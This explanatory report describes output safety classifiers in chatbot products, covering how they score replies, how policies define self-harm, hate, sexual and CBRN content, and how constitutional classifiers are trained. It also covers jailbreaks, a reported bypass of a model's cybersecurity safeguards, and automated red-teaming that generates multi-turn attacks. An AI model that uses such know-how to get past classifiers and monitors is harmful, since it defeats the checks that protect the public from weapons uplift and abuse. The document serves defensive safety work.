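# Output safety classifiers in language-model products: self-harm, hate speech, sexual content and CBRN uplift

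## What an output classifier does

An output safety classifier automatically scores a chatbot's responses for harmful content. Depending on the score, it can let the text through, block it, replace it or refer it for closer review. It is separate from the language model that writes the text and from the training that makes that model refuse some requests. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude respectively, both run such classifiers on their products. The classifiers screen for harms including encouragement of suicide and self-harm, hate speech, sexual content, and CBRN uplift, which is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what a person could get from other sources.

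### Why a model that already refuses gets a second check

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it takes all the text so far (the user's message, any attached files and whatever it has already written), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the end. A 300-word reply takes roughly 400 steps. The reply is complete only after the last step, so a product that shows words as they arrive may display half a harmful passage before any system can check the whole reply.

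A language model generates refusals the same way it generates other text. Developers train it on examples and graded answers until a polite refusal is the most likely response to a request for a chemical weapon. But this tendency depends on an enormous number of probabilities, which a strange enough prompt can shift. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that shifts them so that the model produces what its safeguards should prevent.

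*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only its refusal training, the model blocked 14% of them. Adding classifiers that checked both the prompts and the replies cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The size of the drop matters more than the 86% itself, which is no guide to ordinary traffic because the prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known.

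Models have since become much harder to persuade to give harmful answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives Astra a score of 0.998 for safe responses to the most severe biology prompts, tested without the classifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, scored 0.943. One might conclude from these scores that the filter is becoming redundant.

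SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of an OpenAI model that, with the biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models had refused under the same conditions. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused throughout, and after SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the test. This is one lapse on one benchmark, but it is the kind of failure that a second layer of protection, such as an output classifier, is meant to cover.

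The second layer helps only if it fails on different prompts from the first. OpenAI therefore trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

A classifier is also quicker to change than the language model it monitors. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. Within weeks, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. However, the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

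### One message's route through a product

Suppose a pharmacology student gives Claude Fable 5.2 a paper on drug design and asks it to explain one of the figures. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives enough detail to trace what happens to the student's message.

1. Classifiers check the prompt. They cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, web search results and files, so the attached paper can set off a block even if the typed question is innocent.
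2. If nothing fires, the model starts to generate its reply, token by token.
3. Classifiers check the reply too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes the biology classifier as covering both the request for help and any harmful output, and a block can come midway through an answer. At OpenAI, a suspicious pattern in the model's internal activity can pause the text on its way to the user while a separate check decides whether to resume or stop.
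4. The product delivers the reply, blocks it, or falls back, which means that it sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

The student has a fair chance of getting the fallback. Anthropic treats drug design as dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, and currently advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. On a fallback, Claude reruns the blocked request on another model, Opus 5, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Opus has its own safeguards, so the rerun can fail too. The conversation then stays on Opus. If the student switches back to Fable, the original question may trigger the same check again because it is still in the conversation. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, get no fallback.

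A user who thinks the block was a mistake can report it, and Anthropic uses such reports to narrow its classifiers. OpenAI may send an account that crosses set risk thresholds in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. It can then monitor the account more closely, use a stricter blocking configuration, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account.

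### What the classifier gets to read

An input classifier evaluates only the prompt, and an output classifier, in its simplest form, evaluates only the reply. However, whether a reply is harmful can depend on the prompt. "Yes, that would work, but use less of it" is good advice about salt in a soup, but could help someone cause harm if the question was about a poison. An exchange classifier can distinguish these cases because it evaluates the reply together with the prompt.

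In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers replaced a pair of separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier and had people attack both arrangements. The exchange classifier showed 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. It also needed 50% more computing power, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The company then reduced the computing power needed by adding a lightweight screening step before the exchange classifier.

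Offline monitoring is distinct from output classification, although companies often list the two together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names three layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption". The offline layer examines conversations afterwards, too late to stop a given reply. It can, however, detect a pattern across twenty conversations, none of which would look alarming alone, and the company can then act against the account.

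### Right and wrong flags

Most classifiers produce a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the product's developer decides how high the score must be to trigger any action. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, of which 20 are harmful. The classifier flags 30 replies, 15 of them harmful.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score above which the classifier acts | At a threshold of 0.8, a reply scoring 0.83 stops and one scoring 0.79 goes out |
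| False positive | Acceptable content that the classifier flags | 15 of the 30 flagged replies are harmless |
| False negative | Harmful content that the classifier misses | 5 of the 20 harmful replies reach the user |
| Recall | The share of harmful cases that the classifier flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are harmful | 15 of 30, or 50% |
| Jailbreak | A way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent | A reworded request draws out an answer that the plain request did not |
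| Universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that works on most harmful questions in a domain | One method draws detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on a tester's list |

False positives can involve plainly harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when a writer asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026, the product switched to a weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer. Some false positives are deliberate, though. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

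OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the recall of the company's monitoring system on a test set of deliberately hard biology cases: 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on the model's replies and 94.8% overall. If "overall" means that at least one of the two checks caught the case, both checks missed 5.2% of cases. That is four times the roughly 1.3% (12.3% of 10.3%) expected if their misses were independent. The two checks therefore probably tend to miss the same cases, so adding the second one helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Recall also doesn't account for false positives, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%.

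### Four harms, four different problems

The same machinery serves all four kinds of content, but what counts as a mistake differs a great deal between them.

A single detailed, correct answer about CBRN weapons could get someone past an obstacle, and nobody can take it back, which is a reason to block broadly. OpenAI is less concerned about single answers. Its working hypothesis is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would slow the whole project even if one reply got past one layer of safeguards. This seems plausible for a novice, who will get stuck repeatedly. It is less reassuring about an expert who lacks one piece of knowledge, and OpenAI's own threat model includes direct help to experts as a further concern.

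In self-harm the person at risk is usually the user, so a safety system needs to recognize signs of risk in the user as well as check the model's reply. A classifier can look for replies that encourage suicide or describe methods, but blocking such a reply does not end the danger, and a bare refusal may leave someone in distress without help. The signs of risk may also lie outside the reply. In the difficult conversations OpenAI uses to test its models, the user's intent typically becomes clear only over several messages. The company has added a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations.

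Whether text is hate speech depends on its context and target. The same slur can appear in a history lesson about propaganda, be used between friends who belong to the group it names, or be aimed at a stranger. The category's boundaries are also unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its separate tests for "hate" and "harassment" because the two overlapped.

Whether sexual content is acceptable depends partly on the age and consent of the people depicted, and the text may not establish either. A love scene between adults can be acceptable in a product for adults, but sexual content about a child is never acceptable. The same scene may be fine for an adult reader and wrong for a younger one, so the product also needs the user's age, which the reply doesn't contain. OpenAI applies stricter limits on sexual content to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, so if it wrongly predicts whether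 a user is under 18, the filter applies the wrong limits.

### Early history

Automatic scoring of this kind began with comments written by people. In 2017 Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, released Perspective, a service that scored online comments by how likely readers were to find them "toxic", roughly meaning rude enough to drive others out of a discussion. News sites used the scores to sort comments for human moderators. In 2022 OpenAI released a moderation endpoint, an online service that scored text from developers' programs for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but had no separate category for weapons of mass destruction.

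In 2023, developers began to release guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, for anyone to download. Meta's Llama Guard came first, followed in 2024 by Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, criticised the existing open models because they judged only complete responses and most labelled content only as safe or unsafe, even though their developers disagreed about what was unsafe. Qwen3Guard includes a version that checks a response token by token, and it adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. Developers can count controversial prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the public Aegis test set, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in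 loose mode, on a scale to 100 that combines precision and recall. On OpenAI's moderation test set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode, a reversal that reflects the different standards used to label the two sets.

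## How policies define the four kinds of harmful content

Labelling standards begin as written policies. A hate speech policy can run to pages of definitions, exceptions and examples, but a classifier has to return something a program can act on, such as a category name, a yes or no, or a number. A company therefore divides harm into categories and writes a short definition of each. People or language models use these definitions to label thousands of example texts, and developers train the classifier on the results. OpenAI notes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a conventional classifier is not given the policy directly. It learns the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common, so it will probably miss any exception that appears in the policy but in none of the examples.

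The moderation endpoint documented in OpenAI's *Moderations* returns a score and a true-or-false flag for each of 13 categories, plus an overall flag that is true if any of the 13 is. If a chatbot's reply calls an ethnic group subhuman, the "hate" flag should be true, and so should "hate/threatening" if the reply also calls for violence. For the same reply, Llama Guard 4 outputs "unsafe" followed by the code for hate, one of 14 hazards defined in Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. Qwen3Guard outputs a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe), a category and whether the chatbot refused. The category here would be "Unethical Acts", which in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also covers stereotypes, insults, defamation and other content, so a developer can't use this label to count hate speech alone.

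### Three published lists

| Harm | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Meta's Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Three labels: promoting or depicting it, a speaker's own intent, and encouragement or instructions | One hazard: enabling, encouraging or endorsing suicide, self-injury or disordered eating | One category: advocating it, encouraging it or detailing methods |
| Hate speech | "Hate" and "hate/threatening", with harassment separate | One hazard: demeaning or dehumanising people for sensitive personal characteristics | Part of "Unethical Acts" |
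| Sexual content | "Sexual" and "sexual/minors" | Separate hazards for erotica, child sexual exploitation and sex-related crimes | One category for all sexual content |
| CBRN weapons | No label of their own; "illicit/violent" covers advice on procuring any weapon | "Indiscriminate Weapons" | Part of "Violent", which covers making, acquiring and using weapons |

Content can match a label without breaking a rule. OpenAI's moderation endpoint applies its violence label to any text that depicts death, violence or physical injury, including most war novels. For ChatGPT, OpenAI has a much narrower rule against graphic or gratuitous gore, and it covers help with violent crime under a separate heading. Developers who use the endpoint still have to decide which flags should block a reply.

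Other lists are longer. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* has 23 categories, and *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for text and images, lists more than 80 fine-grained types of risk. These differences make guard models hard to compare. Meta leaves competitors out of its published results because their models typically follow different policies from the one Meta used for training.

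Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is meant to accommodate such differences, but the Qwen team assigned it automatically. It trained some models to lean towards flagging texts and others to lean towards passing them, ran them on training texts they had not seen, and labelled a text controversial when the two kinds of model disagreed. The label therefore marks texts near the boundary in Qwen's own data, which may not be the texts that people from different countries or professions would disagree about.

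### Self-harm: distress and requests for methods

All three policies prohibit replies that urge a user to attempt suicide but allow replies that describe the warning signs of depression and give a crisis line number.

The difficult case is a user who writes that they want to die and asks how to do it. The chatbot has to respond warmly and attentively to the disclosure while refusing to provide methods. OpenAI's endpoint labels the two parts separately. The "self-harm/intent" label covers a speaker who expresses an intention to harm themselves, and "self-harm/instructions" covers encouragement or advice on how to do it. Either label sets the overall flag to true, so a developer who blocks every flagged message will cut people off when they disclose that they are suicidal.

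Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard have no equivalent of the intent label. Their definitions cover content that encourages self-harm or helps with it, so they don't cover a plain statement of despair. They can be used to check that a reply withholds methods, but a product that relies on them needs another way to detect that the user is in danger.

The definitions also differ on fiction. OpenAI's general self-harm label covers content that depicts suicide, so it can apply to a suicide scene in a novel. Meta's definition covers the same scene only if it enables, encourages or endorses suicide.

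### Hate speech: quotation, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Hate policies protect groups defined by a list of characteristics. OpenAI names race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. Meta also names gender identity and serious disease. Neither list includes age or political opinion. OpenAI gives chess players as an example of an unprotected group, so it classes hateful content aimed at them as harassment. A reply that calls an ethnic group subhuman clearly violates a hate policy, and a factual account of racial segregation laws is clearly allowed.

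A user may paste in a racist message they have received and ask for help answering it. A good reply may need to quote the message, repeating its words. OpenAI's definition covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes" hate, and a quotation in a rebuttal does none of these. The same is true of counter-speech, which answers hate and often repeats part of it. However, a classifier trained on examples may learn to recognize hateful words better than the purpose for which they are used. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models may be biased in how they treat certain demographic terms, and describes adding synthetic sentences to the training data to reduce the problem.

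Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, are harder still, because a chatbot belongs to no group. Whether it may write one has to depend on the identity of the user, which it can't check, or of a character in a story. None of the three published definitions mentions quotation, counter-speech or reclaimed words, so the result depends on how the people or models labelling the examples treated these cases. A longer version of Meta's definition, in its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, also rules out content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes", which could include a lesson plan that lists stereotypes for a class to discuss.

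### Sexual content: adult fiction, education and minors

The three policies define sexual content involving adults differently. OpenAI's label covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and explicitly excludes sex education and wellness. Meta's covers responses that contain erotica. Qwen's covers any sexual imagery, references or descriptions featuring individuals, which on a literal reading could include a leaflet on safe sex.

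OpenAI's wording clearly allows an explanation of how contraception works, even if a teenager asked for it. An explicit love scene between two adults in a novel matches all three definitions, so the developer of a product for adults has to choose to allow it. Sexualising a minor is a clear violation, even in fiction.

Small differences in wording matter most for texts that have a good reason to mention both children and sex. Meta's hazard covers responses that "contain, describe, enable, encourage, or endorse" the sexual abuse of children. Taken literally, "describe" includes a court report or a survivor's account of their own childhood. OpenAI's label applies only to sexual content, so a survivor's account, which isn't meant to arouse, should fall outside it. Fiction creates the opposite risk, that a classifier will miss sexual content about a child. A writer may never give a character's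 age, or may state that a character is 19 when every other detail points to a child, so the classifier has to infer the age from details such as a school year.

Qwen's published definition lists several illegal or unethical acts, including rape and incest, but has no separate entry for minors. A developer therefore can't use the category label alone to set a stricter rule for minors.

### CBRN weapons: vaccine and toxin research

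Meta's "Indiscriminate Weapons" hazard covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse the creation of CBRN weapons or high-yield explosives. Helping someone make a nerve agent would clearly violate this policy, but explaining high-school chemistry would not.

A lot of legitimate science lies between these two. A team developing a vaccine may have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A laboratory that tests shellfish for saxitoxin, a natural nerve poison, needs a small supply of the toxin to calibrate its instruments. Saxitoxin is also on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the most tightly controlled of the treaty's three lists.

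*Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example of rules for chemical weapons. The rules restrict any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising a Schedule 1 chemical, and they count ordering controlled chemicals as acquisition. On a literal reading, the shellfish laboratory can't ask where to buy its reference sample. The treaty permits limited amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, but the rules contain no such exception. One would be hard to apply, since anybody can claim to work in a laboratory.

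False positives mostly affect specialists. The researchers' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, and 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection of real chatbot logs, the classifiers blocked 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused.

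Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the exam questions at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is that small classifiers handle advanced chemistry poorly. That part should shrink as classifiers improve, but even a perfect analysis of the chemistry would not reveal who was asking.

### The classifier constitution

These chemical-weapons rules are half of a classifier constitution, a plain-language document defining what a classifier should restrict and what it should allow. Developers generate training examples from both halves, so changing the wording changes what the classifier learns.

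The harmful part of the published example is short. Besides the rules on Schedule 1 chemicals, it restricts help with evading export controls and suppliers' checks on orders. The harmless part is much longer. It includes plenty of innocent chemistry, such as cooking, common medicines, batteries and the colours of fireworks, and ordinary requests unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening advice. The researchers also listed phishing scams, counterfeit money and ransomware as harmless because this classifier was meant only to detect chemical weapons content. They left the model's other safeguards to refuse help with fraud.

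Developers can easily collect ordinary harmless text, so the researchers tested whether a list of permitted topics adds much. They trained classifiers using a fixed pool of such text, with and without examples generated from the list. Including the examples raised robustness to attacks by over 40%.

The threshold probably explains this. If a classifier gives high scores to innocent questions about swimming-pool chlorine, developers have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, and any attack with a similar score then gets through. A classifier trained on many examples of harmless chemistry gives the pool questions low scores, so developers can lower the threshold. They can use the improvement to catch more attacks, block fewer innocent users, or do some of each.

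In preliminary experiments, the researchers also looked for topics that one version of the classifier wrongly blocked, added them to the harmless list and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives. Anthropic later rewrote its biology constitution for Claude Fable 5. Such revisions will probably never be finished. *ConsisGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model built around a written constitution, does not assume its rules are exhaustive and warns that incomplete or ambiguous rules can still cause errors.

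### Who should draw the lines

With a constitution of this kind, the company that trains the classifier decides what counts as harmful. Alternatively, each developer can write a policy and supply it with the content when the classifier runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way. It comes in two sizes that anyone can download, and it outputs its reasoning before its classification, so a developer can see how it applied the policy.

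OpenAI suggests that a video-game forum might want this to find posts about cheating, and a review site might want it to find fake reviews. A general list of harms is unlikely to include either. Developers can also revise their policy and try it immediately, whereas a conventional classifier needs new labelled examples and retraining. OpenAI has seen the approach work especially well when a harm is new, examples are scarce or a slow answer is acceptable.

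A fixed policy has an accuracy advantage that is hard to quantify. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model receives several policies at once and gets credit only if it applies all of them correctly. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, against 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the internal OpenAI tool they are based on. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these scores suggest. If there were five policies and mistakes on each were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score only about 47%.

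All of those models read a policy at run time, so the test doesn't measure what a developer gives up by not training a classifier. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, but it gives no figures. Results on ToxicChat, a public set of real chatbot queries, suggest that the loss may be small. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 79.3 and 79.9 on a combined measure of precision and recall. In the Qwen team's tests, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. The companies ran these tests separately, so the three-point gap between their best scores may mean little. The 14-point gap between Qwen3Guard's two modes is harder to dismiss because it comes from a single model. It suggests that a policy that fits the product can matter more than the choice between a trained classifier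 and one that reads its policy.

Reading a policy is also slow and uses a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of the total. For biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out everything on the subject, then applies the detailed policy only to that content with Safety Reasoner. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

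Several developers of guard models have tried to combine the two approaches. SingGuard and the model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) come with a default list that operators can narrow, extend or replace. The YuFeng team borrowed its default from S-Eval, an existing safety benchmark, arguing that a new proprietary standard could introduce its own biases. Meta also took 13 of Llama Guard's 14 hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and lets developers rewrite the hazard descriptions in the model's prompt.

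A model that accepts a new policy may not follow it well. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that LlavaGuard's developers advertised their image classifier as configurable but trained and tested it on a single policy. Some models don't accept new policies at all. *OwlSight* (2026) compared safety monitors using its own definitions for gpt-oss-safeguard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4, but had to use Qwen3Guard's fixed categories.

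A developer who can narrow a list of prohibited content can also delete the entry on weapons. This power hardly matters for a forum's rules on cheating, because the developer knows the community and bears most of the consequences of a bad rule. But the victims of a chemical weapon may never have used the product, so a company that hosts a model has a strong reason to keep its own CBRN policy, whatever policies its customers add. Such a policy doesn't help with a downloadable model, because whoever runs the model can remove the filter.

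### Where the law fixes the line

The law limits how companies and developers can handle sexual images of children. Possessing them is a crime in most of the world, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. US federal law also requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to search for it.

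In November 2026, OpenAI released a free classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. Organisations can get access only if they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). In a test by one early partner, the classifier also detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

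Laws on text vary more between countries. The main US statutes on child sexual abuse material concern visual depictions, so a written story falls under obscenity law, which is harder to apply. Canada's criminal code also covers some written material. A chatbot policy that bans all sexual stories about minors therefore goes further than the law clearly requires in some countries.

Law gives less guidance on the other harms. The list of chemicals in Anthropic's example constitution comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty binds states and contains no rules about what a chatbot may write. National laws on hate speech conflict. Germany criminalises some incitement to hatred that the US Constitution protects, so a single worldwide hate-speech policy can't match the law in both countries.

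## Building the training data and training the classifier

Once a company has settled its policy, it has to find or make thousands of labelled examples to train its own classifier. Real examples are scarce for chemical weapons, and waiting for users to supply them would mean waiting for people to misuse the product. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the January 2025 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how to generate the examples from the constitution instead.

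Anthropic still uses this method. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published a year later, trained its classifiers on data made the same way. In August 2026, after rewriting the biology constitution for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic developed new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests, partly because Anthropic had decided to block less.

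### From rules to examples

The process starts with a "helpful-only" model, which has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The researchers give it the categories in the constitution and ask it to write prompts for each. For "explaining the chemistry of soap", it might write a student's question about why soap lifts grease. For "acquiring restricted chemicals", it writes a request that an ordinary chatbot would refuse. The model then writes harmful and harmless responses.

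Each text takes its label from the category it was generated for, so nobody has to read the texts to label them. This makes the method cheap, but it can also mislabel texts. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, and if its refusals went into the data marked "harmful", the classifier would learn to flag polite refusals. Another language model therefore reads the texts and removes refusals and off-topic responses, a step the researchers call crucial.

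The researchers then augment the data by making altered copies of each example. They translate the texts, paraphrase them, place them under different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot) and apply known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. These changes should preserve the meaning, so each copy keeps the original's label. The classifiers became more robust as the researchers used more kinds of alteration, more data or a larger model.

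A classifier trained this way might learn to recognise only the alterations in its training data. The paper's test with machine-written jailbreaks is fairly reassuring, because it used attack techniques that the researchers had kept out of that data. However, some of these techniques also seemed to make the chatbot's answers worse, and the researchers suspect that the output classifier was more likely to flag those answers.

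### Automated attacks and harmless text

Automated red-teaming adds harder cases to the training data. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks, outlines a conversation in several stages and then writes each stage, producing attacks that span many messages. Researchers run these attacks against a target system and use other models to judge whether its output was harmful.

The researchers' first test for which attacks to keep was too easy. Many of the attacks that passed had produced harmful text that didn't answer the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The researchers therefore kept an attack only if its answer overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question asked directly. They also added about as many harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons, so that the classifier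 wouldn't treat every mention of a weapon as an attack.

This material improved the prototype classifiers, but the team left it out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the innocent questions were too similar to the restricted categories and made the labels noisy. When the team does include it, the attacks and innocent questions together generally make up less than 2% of the training examples. Automated red-teaming is therefore a minor, optional source of training data, and the classifier learns mostly from the plainer generated examples and their altered copies.

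To limit false positives, the researchers also add large pools of ordinary prompts and responses to the examples generated from the harmless half of the constitution. They collected these pools from contractors instead of users' conversations to protect users' privacy, but people paid to write to a chatbot may not write as the public does. The harmless half covers three groups of topics (innocent chemistry, other innocent subjects and harms unrelated to chemistry), and leaving out any one of them made the classifiers worse.

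### The output classifier's loss

Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers to reduce its loss, a figure that measures how wrong it is on the training examples. To build the output classifier, the researchers take a language model and add a value head, a small layer that turns the model's internal state at each token into a single score. For a response of n tokens, the loss is:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, pₙ)

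The label y is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Each p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the complete response will be harmful. For instance, p₅ is its estimate after reading five tokens.

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes much more than hesitant ones. It equals −ln(p) for a harmful response and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. If the response is harmful, an estimate of p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and an estimate of p = 0.1 adds 2.30. Because the formula adds up the penalty at every token, the classifier has to predict early where a response is heading to reach a low loss.

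The next-token loss is the standard loss for training language models. It penalises the model for failing to predict each next token of the text, regardless of whether the text is harmful. The researchers include it as a regulariser, which discourages the model from fitting the labels too narrowly and losing its general language ability. The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of this term.

Labelling every token with the verdict on the whole response can make the classifier flag harmless text. Suppose two responses both open with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide", and one goes on to describe a weapon and the other a bookshelf. The shared opening then appears in the training data with opposite labels, and the classifier minimises its total loss by scoring it 0.5. That is a reasonable forecast of whether the full response will be harmful, but the opening itself contains nothing harmful, and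 a product with a threshold just below 0.5 would cut off the bookshelf instructions.

The simplest choice for each p is the score at that token alone. The alternative is the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far. The table compares them on an invented four-token response that is harmless but gets one mistakenly high score.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
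| Per-token score | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.64 |
| Cumulative maximum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.72 |

Per-token scoring rewards the classifier for recovering after the second token, but in a product a threshold of 0.5 would already have stopped the response. The cumulative maximum penalizes the mistake through the last token, which matches how the product behaves. It should also pull the scores of shared openings below 0.5, since a high score there is penalized at every later token of a harmless response.

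The drawback is that the correction reaches only the highest-scoring token. In the example, the classifier gets no correction to its scores for tokens 3 and 4, which can make training unstable. The researchers therefore begin with per-token scores and gradually blend in the cumulative maximum, until they use only the maximum from three-quarters of the way through training. They report that the maximum improved performance. For its later probes, Anthropic used a different loss that gives little weight to tokens the probe scores as harmless.

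In the researchers' tests, a classifier that used a value head to score every token did worse than one that gave its verdict as a language model normally would, by completing a sentence about whether the text was harmful. They used the sentence-completion design for the input classifier but kept the value head for the output classifier because it made it simpler to check a response during generation.

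Classifiers built from a model with no chat training beat those built from the finished chatbot, probably because the chatbot has already been trained on a different definition of harm. For example, it may treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, even though this constitution restricts only chemical weapons.

### Training sets for guard models

Developers of guard models often rely on labels from people or from other language models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes using both. *Bielik Guard*, a 2026 paper on Polish classifiers by Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, uses labels from volunteers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, instead adapts Anthropic's method to a downloadable model, but that model checks only prompts.

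| | Qwen3Guard | Bielik Guard | HaloGuard 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 1.19 million prompts and responses | 6,885 texts | 1,259,451 prompts |
| Origin of the texts | People and language models | Real prompts and social media | Language models, guided by a constitution |
| Origin of the labels | People, and votes by several Qwen models | Seven or eight volunteers per text, on average | The part of the constitution behind each text |
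| Treatment of disagreement | A "controversial" label | The share of volunteers who chose each category | No vote among labellers |

The Qwen team used language models to write prompts. Chatbots with safety training rarely produce unsafe responses, so the team got those from base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained as assistants. It labelled the material by combining votes from several versions of Qwen, using a small set of human labels as a guide. When checked against human labels, the votes scored above 0.9 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Voting removes one model's random errors but not errors that all the models make, and models from one family probably share quite a few.

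The team then split the data in two and used models trained on one half to find and correct remaining label errors in the other. This raised average benchmark scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points out of 100. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the model became more permissive and passed some borderline texts that it had previously flagged.

Both Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard use pairs of similar prompts to stop the classifier from relying on single words. The Qwen team pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", which teaches the classifier that "make" is harmless. But the classifier can still tell these two prompts apart by the word "bomb" alone. HaloGuard's pairs keep the topic and the dangerous vocabulary and change only the purpose, so a question about building a bomb might be paired with a journalist's question about how police investigate one. The HaloGuard team uses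 language models to build such pairs for every harmful subcategory in a constitution with 2,940 subcategories in total. This takes a lot of work, but much less than if people wrote the pairs.

### When labellers disagree

Most training sets reduce several people's opinions of a text to one label, but Wróbel and colleagues keep the percentages. If 66% of volunteers call a text hateful, the classifier trains towards 0.66, and the developer who uses it decides what score is high enough to act on. Binary cross-entropy suits this well because it pushes the score of a disputed text towards the share of people who objected to it. The same property pushes the score of a shared opening towards 0.5, but here the effect is intended.

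Professional labelling often aims instead to have labellers apply the researchers' definitions consistently, whether or not they agree with them. For the benchmark in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), labellers studied the list of categories, completed trial work and had to pass an exam. The researchers reviewed a first batch of 200 conversations, sent back work with high error rates and later checked random samples every day.

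The better approach depends on the harm. The share of volunteers who object is a sensible label for an insult, since offence depends partly on what people think, but it would be a poor label for a question about purifying a toxin, which most volunteers couldn't judge.

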